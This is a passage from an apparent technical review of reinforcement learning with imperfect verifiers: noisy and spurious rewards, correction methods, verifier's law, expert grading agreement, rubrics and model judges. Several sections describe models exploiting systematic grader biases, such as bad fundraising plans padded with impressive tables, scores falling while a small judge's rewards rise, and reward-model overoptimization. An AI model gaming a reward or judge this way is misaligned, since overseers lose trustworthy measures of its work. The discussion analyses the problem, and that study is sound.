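In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, training with any verifier whose J is above zero eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect one, but noise slows it down. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. By the same rule, training on the first reader's verdicts would take about 1.8 times as many steps as training on perfect ones.

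To test this, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems, using real test results but flipping some of them at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
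| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The claim that noise only slows learning is less well supported, because every noisy run ended below the clean one and all stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to see if they would catch up. The collapse in the last row may also be partly an artefact of the length limit, since responses that exceeded it automatically got no reward.

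The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because the model started out failing most of the time. When 10 of a model's 100 attempts are right, the strict verifier rewards three attempts, all of them correct, while the lenient one rewards 73, of which 63 are wrong. Under the equation that Rad and colleagues derive, the strict verifier has the advantage at this stage, and the lenient one has it later, when most attempts are right and false rejections become the main source of noise. A lenient verifier therefore does more harm than a strict one on difficult work that a model has barely begun to master.

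Their equations also predict that training narrows the range of approaches a model uses. When a task has several good approaches, the one most common at the start replaces the others, even with a perfect verifier. That does little harm when a problem has one right answer, but a model that wrote the same kind of fundraising plan for every charity would be much less useful.

### Apparent gains from wrong answers

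In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported a result in *Spurious Rewards* that seemed to contradict this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with answer keys made of the model's own wrong answers. A correct answer should never earn a reward under such a key, so J could not be positive. Yet accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by as much as 24 points and ended within 5 points of the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. Random rewards also improved accuracy.

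Researchers have explained this result in several ways. Shao and colleagues thought that RL brought out ways of reasoning the model had learned in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test material, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards mostly change how varied the model's attempts are, because of the cap on the size of updates. All of these explanations involve something the model already had, and none implies that a model can learn a new skill from rewards unrelated to the quality of its work.

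Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a simpler problem: many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with those lists using software and a model judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They say that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

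After training on the cleaned set of wrong answers, the same model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 10 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Training on wrong answers was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. Much of the original gain could therefore have come from better formatting and from answers that were labeled wrong but were actually correct.

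When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, the model scored 7 to 28 points lower than before training. When they used the model's own mistakes instead, the answers were easier to learn, and the average reward was about two and a half times as large as with correct answers. This training made the model more confident in mistakes it already tended to make. Its accuracy with one attempt was slightly higher than before training, but with several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before.

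The equations for J would predict a complete collapse here, since a correct answer never earns a reward. But those equations treat each question separately, and the wrong answer differs from one question to the next. The damage also depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it. Every attempt then gets zero reward, so all the weights are zero and only the computing is wasted. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes produces it, and training then reinforces it.

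Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active wrong labels by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 per cent on six mathematics tests. Training with 90 per cent of the labels wrong but inactive raised the average to 36.2 per cent, while training with 90 per cent wrong and active lowered it to 21.7 per cent. A typing error in an answer key is likely to be inactive, but a plausible misconception is likely to be active, because the model may have picked it up from the same textbooks as the person who wrote the key.

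### Errors people really make

Answer keys made entirely of wrong answers are an extreme case, so Zhu and Kang also studied ordinary human mistakes. They used BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a query in the database language SQL meant to answer it. For 600 randomly chosen questions, one researcher proposed a correction where the query seemed wrong, and another checked the correction. They corrected 372, or 62 per cent.

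They then trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original and on the corrected questions. On a separate test set that other people had already corrected, the models trained on the original questions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. This is their most relevant result for practical work, because the errors came from ambiguous questions and complicated data rather than being added by an experimenter. It also shows that correcting a few hundred examples can be worth the effort.

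### Why another study found little harm

A month later, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reported much smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems. Each time the model made a group of attempts at a problem, they flipped all the group's test results with a fixed probability. Without noise, the model passed 89 per cent of the tests for 90 other problems. With noise rates of up to 20 per cent, the average loss was less than 1 percentage point, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40 per cent.

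These averages are imprecise. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model always lost marks for presenting its code incorrectly, even when the experimenters had flipped the results, so some of its improvement may have been in formatting.

Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the lesson the model takes from it. If this happens with probability p, the average lesson points in the right direction at 1 − 2p times full strength, which is 0.6 at 20 per cent noise and zero at 50 per cent. Flipping verdicts on individual attempts does more damage because it scrambles the comparisons within the group. Plesner and colleagues' best score was 0.900 without noise. At 10 per cent noise, it was 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, 0.864 when they flipped individual attempts and 0.854 when they flipped individual tests, though they ran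 the last two settings only twice. The difference may still help explain why Rad and colleagues, who flipped individual attempts, saw larger losses relative to what the model had to gain.

The results of Zhu and Kang are compatible, mainly because their errors were fixed rather than random. If a model practises each of 1,000 questions ten times and 20 per cent of verdicts are wrong at random, about six questions will get more wrong verdicts than right ones. If the same number of errors is instead tied to particular questions, 200 questions will get the wrong verdict all ten times. Zhu and Kang make this point against earlier work that flipped rewards at random. Most automatic verifiers are programs that apply fixed rules, so they give the same answer the same verdict every time.

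Fixed errors can still average out across questions if they are unrelated, just as random label errors do when a model learns from examples. Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 1.5 points when only 10 per cent of the answer key was wrong. The two studies' results are therefore fairly close at low error rates, but a direct comparison is unreliable because they used different models and tasks.

The worst errors follow a pattern across many questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable verifiers, calls errors "systematic" only when they are tied to a feature of the model's output, such as a keyword or layout. A model can learn to include or avoid such a feature, but it can't learn to trigger a random error. With systematic errors, the average J may therefore look acceptable while training goes wrong.

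For example, the shelter's first reader accepts 85 per cent of good plans and, on average, 30 per cent of bad ones. Suppose a tenth of bad plans include an impressive table of projected donations, and she accepts 90 per cent of those and about 23 per cent of the rest. A bad plan with a table then gets a higher average reward than a good plan. As the model writes more bad plans with tables, her false-positive rate rises towards 90 per cent and J falls from 0.55 towards −0.05. This can happen without the model intending any deception, though deliberate exploitation of a judge is a related danger.

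Something similar may have happened when Plesner and colleagues replaced the real tests with model judges that had to predict whether the code would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 from real tests. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, though it was still above the untrained model's 0.487. The smaller judge accepted over 90 per cent of correct code, so its main weakness seems to have been accepting wrong code. But Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge, and they caution that they can't tell from the results which property of the judge caused the difference.

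### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward r with

(r − b) / (a − b).

For the reader who accepts 85 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, an accepted plan gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.55. A good plan then earns an average of 0.85 × 1.27 − 0.15 × 0.55 = 1 and a bad plan earns an average of 0, which are the rewards a perfect reader would have given. But dividing by J magnifies chance variation, so the method becomes unstable as J approaches zero. It also has no effect if the developer applies it before GRPO compares the rewards within a group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, which cancels the correction.

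Their forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate, which is 15 per cent for this reader. An accepted plan gets a weight of +0.15 and a rejected plan gets −0.85. The weights average zero for good plans and −0.55 for bad ones, so training pushes the model away from bad plans and has no net effect on good ones.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-rejection rate by having a small model recheck a sample of rejected answers. They tested this on four models and six sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score was 41.1 with an ordinary rule-based checker, 43.1 with the rechecks and the forward correction, and 29.6 when a model judge supplied all the rewards. The other three models scored about 1 to 2 points higher with the rechecks and correction than with the rule-based checker.

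These formulas assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption by making false rejections much more common for some answer formats (45 per cent) than for others (5 per cent), with 20 per cent false acceptances throughout. The same answer to a question always got the same verdict. J was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.35 and 0.75, yet uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3 to 17.6. With the corrections, it rose to between 31 and 32. So a positive J does not guarantee progress when errors follow a pattern, but a correction based on average error rates can sometimes still help.

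Zhu and Kang found no such benefit. When half the training answers were wrong, the forward correction did no better overall than plain GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates. Four other modifications of GRPO did not help consistently, and all five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers. Models trained on the original BIRD questions with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected questions.

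They object that methods like this assume that errors are independent and that a developer can estimate how common they are, whereas real errors depend on the question and are hard to predict. The arithmetic supports this objection. If half the answers in a key are wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to those questions and accepts every correct answer to the rest. The false-rejection rate averages about 50 per cent, but for each question it is either 0 or 100 per cent. To fix the rewards, the developer would have to know which questions have the wrong answer. In the format test by Cai and colleagues, the answer key was right, so a correct answer was always more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

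Yang and colleagues try to find and replace wrong labels during training. Their method, online label refinement, trains the model on the original labels for a few rounds and records its most common answer to each question. If that answer becomes steadily more common and has also been the most common one over the whole record, it replaces the label. With half of the labels wrong and active, the method raised the average score on the six mathematics tests from 35.5 to 41.9. With half wrong and inactive, it raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9, about as high as with only a tenth of the labels wrong.

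The method works because learning from correctly labelled questions also helps the model with the others, so it begins to give right answers even where the key is wrong. The supporting theory assumes that, from the start, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. This assumption fails when the model shares a misconception with the key's author. When 90 per cent of the labels were wrong and active, refinement raised the average only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the model's average before any training.

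### Which errors to expect in open-ended work

None of these studies trained a model on open-ended work, which Zhu and Kang leave to future research. Evidence about the people and models that judge such work suggests that their errors are partly random and partly systematic. Readers get tired, misread a figure or happen to be in a generous mood, and these mistakes would differ if they read the plan again. But their tastes and professional habits, the gaps in their rubrics and the fixed preferences of a model judge would affect similar plans in similar ways. Open-ended work is therefore likely to have much more systematic error than the experiments with random flips.

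The available methods for correcting wrong rewards are also poorly suited to open-ended work. Online label refinement counts how often a model gives the same answer, but no two fundraising plans are the same. Someone could group plans by approach and count those, but the most common approach may not be the best. A second reader can find false rejections only if they don't share the first reader's prejudice.

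Rotating the readers would help with some of the systematic error. Suppose that 30 per cent of the fundraisers who score plans reject every plan to sell shares to local residents, while the others accept 85 per cent of the good ones, and that all of them accept 30 per cent of bad conventional plans. If each plan always goes to the same reader, 30 per cent of good share plans never earn a reward. If a different reader scores the plan each time, every good share plan has about a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, compared with 30 per cent for a bad conventional plan, so training favours the good share plan. Rotation turns a fixed error into a random one, so the model needs more training but can still learn.

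If 80 per cent of fundraisers hold the prejudice, however, a good share plan has only a 17 per cent chance of acceptance, and training favours bad conventional plans over it. Neither more readers from the same profession nor more computing can fix this. A model trained on their verdicts needs a different source of judgement to overcome this limit.

Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J before they spend heavily on training. For fundraising plans, this requires past plans whose quality is clear from their results. With 100 good and 100 bad plans, a developer could measure the first reader's J of 0.55 to within about 0.11. Collecting that many is practical, but the result is only an average across all plans. Measuring J as precisely for share plans would take 100 good and 100 bad share plans. If a tenth of all plans are share plans, the developer would have to collect about 2,000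 plans to find them.

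## What makes a task checkable, and how far experts agree

The night shelter's donation function is much easier to check than its fundraising plan. Wei generalizes from differences like this in what he calls verifier's law, that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, the prospects for open-ended work depend on whether people can find good ways to check it. For now, they usually check it by asking for an expert's opinion.

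### Two lists of conditions

Wei names five properties of a task that is easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution looks like, can check one within seconds, and can check many at once. The result of the check correlates closely with the solution's actual quality, and the check can rank many solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, asks how far an AI can practise a task. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt).

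| Condition | Donation function, judged by tests | Fundraising plan, judged by money raised | Fundraising plan, judged by a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good (Wei) | Yes, once someone decides which year counts | Partly: trustees can dispute how much credit the plan deserves | Depends on the reader |
| Fast (Wei) | Seconds | Twelve months | About half an hour |
| Many at once (Wei) | Thousands | One per charity per year | As many as the developer can pay for |
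| Follows quality closely (Wei) | As closely as the tests allow | Loosely: legacies and the economy also matter | Depends on the reader |
| Ranks attempts (Wei) | Roughly, by share of tests passed | Yes, in pounds | Yes, on a scale |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient (Karpathy) | Yes | No | At a price |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes, but late | No, a person has to read it |

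Money raised does better than the tests on one condition, because it ranks plans on a fine scale. It fails badly on Karpathy's first condition, which has no counterpart in Wei's list. A charity that sends a clumsy appeal in January can't send the same donors a better one as if the first had never arrived. A reader solves that problem, since she can judge eight plans for the same charity in the same week, but her verdict isn't automatic. (Developers try to automate it with rubrics and model judges.)

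Wei also compares the work of checking with the work of doing. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as checking the sum. Checking can also take far longer than doing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar division when language models checked each other's answers. They were relatively good at checking Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems. On other tasks, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it, so a model that didn't know a fact was little help in judging another model's answer. A fundraising plan seems closer to this second group. It is much quicker to read than to write, but judging it well takes most of what a good fundraiser knows.

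Whether a check is worth making also depends on the stakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts a task as verifiable if an expert can check the result in an acceptable time for less than somebody is willing to pay. By that definition, the same kind of fundraising plan could be verifiable for a hospital charity that raises £40 million a year but not for a night shelter. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division into easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the hard group contains such different tasks. One response to that essay predicts that tasks that are hard to verify only because checking is expensive will go to AI much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. This seems right, since a charity can pay experts to read a plan now but has to wait to see next year's donations.

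### What would count against the law

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't meet them would have struggled to become popular. This weakens his case, because these benchmarks then include very few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the ones AI has solved. Karpathy, in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), likewise calls benchmarks verifiable "almost by construction". *benchmarking real work* argues that all existing evaluations include too few fuzzy tasks, which have unclear goals or results that are hard to check, and that long software projects contain more of them than the evaluations do.

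The law would be in doubt if AI kept failing at a task that is easy to check, or if it improved as fast on tasks that are hard to check as on easy-to-check ones.

Factoring large numbers is a candidate for the first kind of failure. Anyone can check a proposed set of prime factors by multiplying them together, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a very large number. A wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so a model can't learn from a near miss. Factoring therefore meets Wei's first four conditions but fails the fifth. The short version of his law, that AI will solve anything solvable and easy to verify, is plausible only with that fifth condition included.

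The best evidence on hard-to-check work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a survey that collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based task. The raters had experience of the relevant job, and a rating of at least 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Few of these tasks have an answer key, so AI can improve at work that no machine can check.

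It is harder to tell whether AI is improving more slowly at open-ended work than at checkable work. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is at the fast end of estimates from coding and other standardised tasks. That comparison overstates progress because success in their data hardly depends on task length. Doubling the length lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) by only 0.08. Success rose from 60 to 70 per cent in fifteen months, which raised the log-odds by 0.44 and so counts as more than five doublings, although failures fell by only a quarter. The best model's failures on SWE-bench Verified fell by a similar proportion in six months. The two tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified make the comparison less reliable,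 but it fits the view that AI improves more slowly at open-ended work.

Even a clear gap in speed wouldn't show that checkability caused it. Code is also unusually plentiful, and AI companies have strong reasons to concentrate on it because they use AI coding tools themselves and sell them to other programmers. A fair test would keep the task the same and change only the check. Rad and colleagues did this for one of Wei's conditions by randomly flipping test results on the same Python problems, and noisier checks led to less learning.

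Their experiment used reinforcement learning, and verifier's law is most convincing as a claim about that method. Pretraining taught models to write a competent letter without anyone scoring letters. Karpathy allows for this, writing that skill at an unverifiable task has to come from generalisation, with "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, but in his version a better training method could close the gap.

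### How a task gains a check

Checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, and checking a program is quick with good tests, but someone has to write the key and the tests first. Wei points out that this advance work can make many tasks easier to verify. Sometimes it helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle most answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure names.

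A program could check some parts of a fundraising plan without showing how much the plan will raise. If a developer compiled a database of foundations, with their deadlines and the causes they support, the program could reject any plan that sends a night shelter's application to a foundation that funds only opera. It could also check that the budget adds up.

A check can also become useful because the attempts get better. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, a small program learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both choose their pixels by searching ahead through possible moves. The researcher listed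 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made conceptual mistakes in the rest, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in place of the difficult parts. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a real search and a real debate. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. Pass-or-fail grading would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5, whereas the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards.

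A model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail check when every attempt in a group fails, but it can still learn if the reward is the number of requirements met. Suppose four failed attempts meet 3, 4, 4 and 6 of the 14 requirements. The average reward is 4.25, and training favours the attempt that met 6. The researcher concludes that the task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023 mainly because the attempts were so poor that a check would have scored them all about the same.

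That is a useful warning against assuming that a hard-to-verify task will always be hard to verify, but the case is favourable because the experiment had already succeeded once. Someone could therefore list what a correct version must contain, and meeting all 14 requirements amounts to doing the task. A fundraising plan, by contrast, could meet 14 sensible requirements and still raise very little money.

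### How often professionals agree

Where nobody can build a good check, developers ask professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built this way, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

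Blind grading covered only 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Graders from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

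1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement. By this measure, two experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7 per cent of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Chance agreement is higher still when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in only 12.5 per cent of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who ignored the work and picked the human's at random 87.5 per cent of the time would agree on 78 per cent of pairs. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to how easily graders could tell weak work from a professional's, but chance agreement alone would produce part of the effect.

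Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse microscope images, shows how much difference this can make. A cell biologist and a model judge agreed on 97 per cent of the critical items they both decided, but kappa was only 0.52. The biologist had failed just 8 of 221 items, and the judge caught four of them. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with her on 96 per cent of the items and been useless. For GDPval, chance agreement of 50 per cent would make kappa about 0.42, though ties make that figure approximate.

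Agreement in other fields varies widely and can be low. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) had two experts assess 75 AI tools for medical research. They gave the same rank to 37.3 per cent of the tools and were within one rank for 74.7 per cent. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. These measures differ too much to rank the professions, but disagreement on this scale is normal even among qualified people.

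### What a majority is worth

Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, and that each grader picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

For agreement of 71 per cent, q, the chance that a single grader is right, is about 0.82. A majority of three such graders is right 92 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 96 per cent. By the same reasoning, the automated grader would be right about 74 per cent of the time, so a gap of five points in agreement corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

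Under these assumptions, disagreement between experts adds a modest burden. By the earlier formula for random label errors, a developer who uses single verdicts that are right 82 per cent of the time needs about 2.4 times as many examples as with perfect verdicts. The developer could instead pool several verdicts on each example, but careful grading is slow. In GDPval, an expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, worth $86 at typical wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes, worth $361. Five verdicts would therefore cost about $430, more than paying a professional to do the task.

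An automated grader can also agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although *MedSkillAudit* treats the experts' agreement rate as a realistic upper limit. A grader that was always right would agree with a single expert 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for two experts.

All of this depends on graders making independent errors. The equation's second solution, q = 0.18, shows why this matters, because graders who are usually wrong in the same direction agree exactly as often as graders who are usually right.

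Suppose a tenth of fundraising plans involve selling shares to local residents, which fundraisers distrust. They judge these share plans correctly only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for conventional plans. Agreement is 71 per cent for both kinds of plan, so the agreement figures don't reveal the prejudice. A majority vote of five fundraisers is right about 96 per cent of the time on conventional plans and 4 per cent of the time on share plans. Adding more graders would push these figures towards 100 and zero, so overall accuracy could never rise above 90 per cent.

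### When graders want different things

The calculation also assumed that one piece of work is better. Suppose that two reports are equally sound, and that 82 per cent of professionals prefer the plain one while 18 per cent prefer the one with more charts. Two graders chosen at random again agree 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of five again picks the plain report 96 per cent of the time, even though no grader is wrong. So we can't tell from an agreement rate whether the minority made a mistake or has a different taste. GDPval's graders often considered style, structure and appearance as well as correctness, so some of their disagreement may reflect taste.

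Experts sometimes disagree about how strict to be. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked factual claims in news reporting by AI reached only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Their written reasons showed that they mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. Senior experts then settled the labels and gave guidance on ambiguous claims. This makes labels consistent, and it works well if everyone accepts the chosen standard.

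Jafari and colleagues found disagreements that would be harder to settle this way. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes on eight scales from 1 to 5, then used them to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the raters and from random error.

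One scale measured how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can offer. The most lenient psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they gave high scores only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

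More raters would make the average more stable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of n raters is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.269, averaging three psychiatrists' ratings gives a reliability of 0.525, which matches the paper's figure, and averaging eleven would give 0.8. Adding raters would measure the profession's average opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't show that patients are better off with responses that follow that opinion. With only three raters, the study also can't tell whether a difference between them reflects a school of thought or one person's habits. Some of the disagreement would do no harm in RL, because a rater's uniform strictness cancels out when attempts in the same group are compared.

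Averaging ratings loses useful information when people want opposite things. Suppose half the shelter's trustees want a short plan and rate short ones 5 and long ones 1, while the other half do the reverse. Short and long plans both average 3, and so does a medium-length plan that everyone finds mediocre. A model trained on the averages gets no signal about length, although every trustee has a strong preference. Averaging is useful for removing random errors, but the differences it removes here are real preferences. If the developer had recorded who gave each rating, a model could have learned to write each trustee a plan they would rate 5.

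Tests have the same problem as training. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that when experts differ widely, even a good expert scores poorly against the majority label. For instance, if professionals split 55 to 45 over which of two reports is better, another professional will match the majority of a panel of five only 51 per cent of the time. A model could write reports that many professionals would be glad to use and still look no better than chance on such a test.

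Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that keep disagreement instead of merging it into one label. These methods need more data because each point of view needs its own examples. Somebody still has to decide whose view applies, which is fairly easy for the shelter's plan because the trustees can say what they want. But a model can't learn from the trustees' preferences which plan would raise £400,000.

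## Grading with rubrics and model judges

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every attempt in a training run, so developers often have a model grade them. That model can learn from choices people made earlier, follow a written list of criteria, or compare an attempt with a good answer. Some developers have a model grade its own work.

### From preferences to rubrics

A reward model learns from people's choices. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and the developer trains a language model to give each response a number r, so that the preferred response usually gets the higher one. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is

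1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A reward model trained on human comparisons gives each answer a score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer it, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88 per cent. In reinforcement learning the score serves as the reward, so a model trained on a limited set of comparisons can grade any number of attempts. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

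*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports results on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares chat responses. Models trained with a checker for right answers won 30 to 35 per cent of comparisons, while a model trained with a reward model on chat requests won 61 per cent. The judge and the reward model may favour some of the same qualities, so the gap probably overstates the difference that people would notice.

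A reward model's number doesn't show why one response beat another. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to make the reasons explicit. For each question, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. A criterion has a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important and 0.3 if it is optional, while avoiding a common mistake counts 0.9. A model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

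(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, so Gunjal and colleagues used it for a comparison on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

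| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones when the model had a good answer to work from. Experts may therefore not need to write a rubric for every task, but someone still has to supply good answers. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce what GPT-4o mini scores highly. Training with rubrics also beat training with plain ratings by up to 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, where scores depend much less on the judge.

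Other methods reward a model for matching the reference answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes some that train a checker to recognise equivalent answers and others that use the probability the model gives to the reference. Researchers had tested these only on answers of about ten words. For longer texts, one method counts the words and phrases that a response shares with the reference. A good fundraising plan could score badly on that measure because it takes a different approach from the reference.

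### Models that check their own work

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. The developers trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, and used a second check, called meta-verification, to catch reported faults that did not exist. Training rewards the model for finding and fixing problems in its proofs before it finishes them. As the proofs became harder to check, the developers used more computing power to verify them and trained a better verifier on the results, without new human labels. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that on six mathematics tests, models trained only to check their own solutions did about as well as models trained to solve problems, and sometimes better.

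*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tried self-checking on short stories, whose quality is much more a matter of opinion than the correctness of a mathematical step. The first experiment tested whether a model can recognise better stories than it usually writes. The model wrote N stories for the same request, compared every pair and chose a winner. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, rated the chosen stories better on average than single attempts. The advantage grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

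The developers then used these comparisons as rewards. A frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in each group on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the developers added a criterion, which got half the total weight while the older ones shared the rest. They meant the changing target to be harder to exploit than a fixed rubric.

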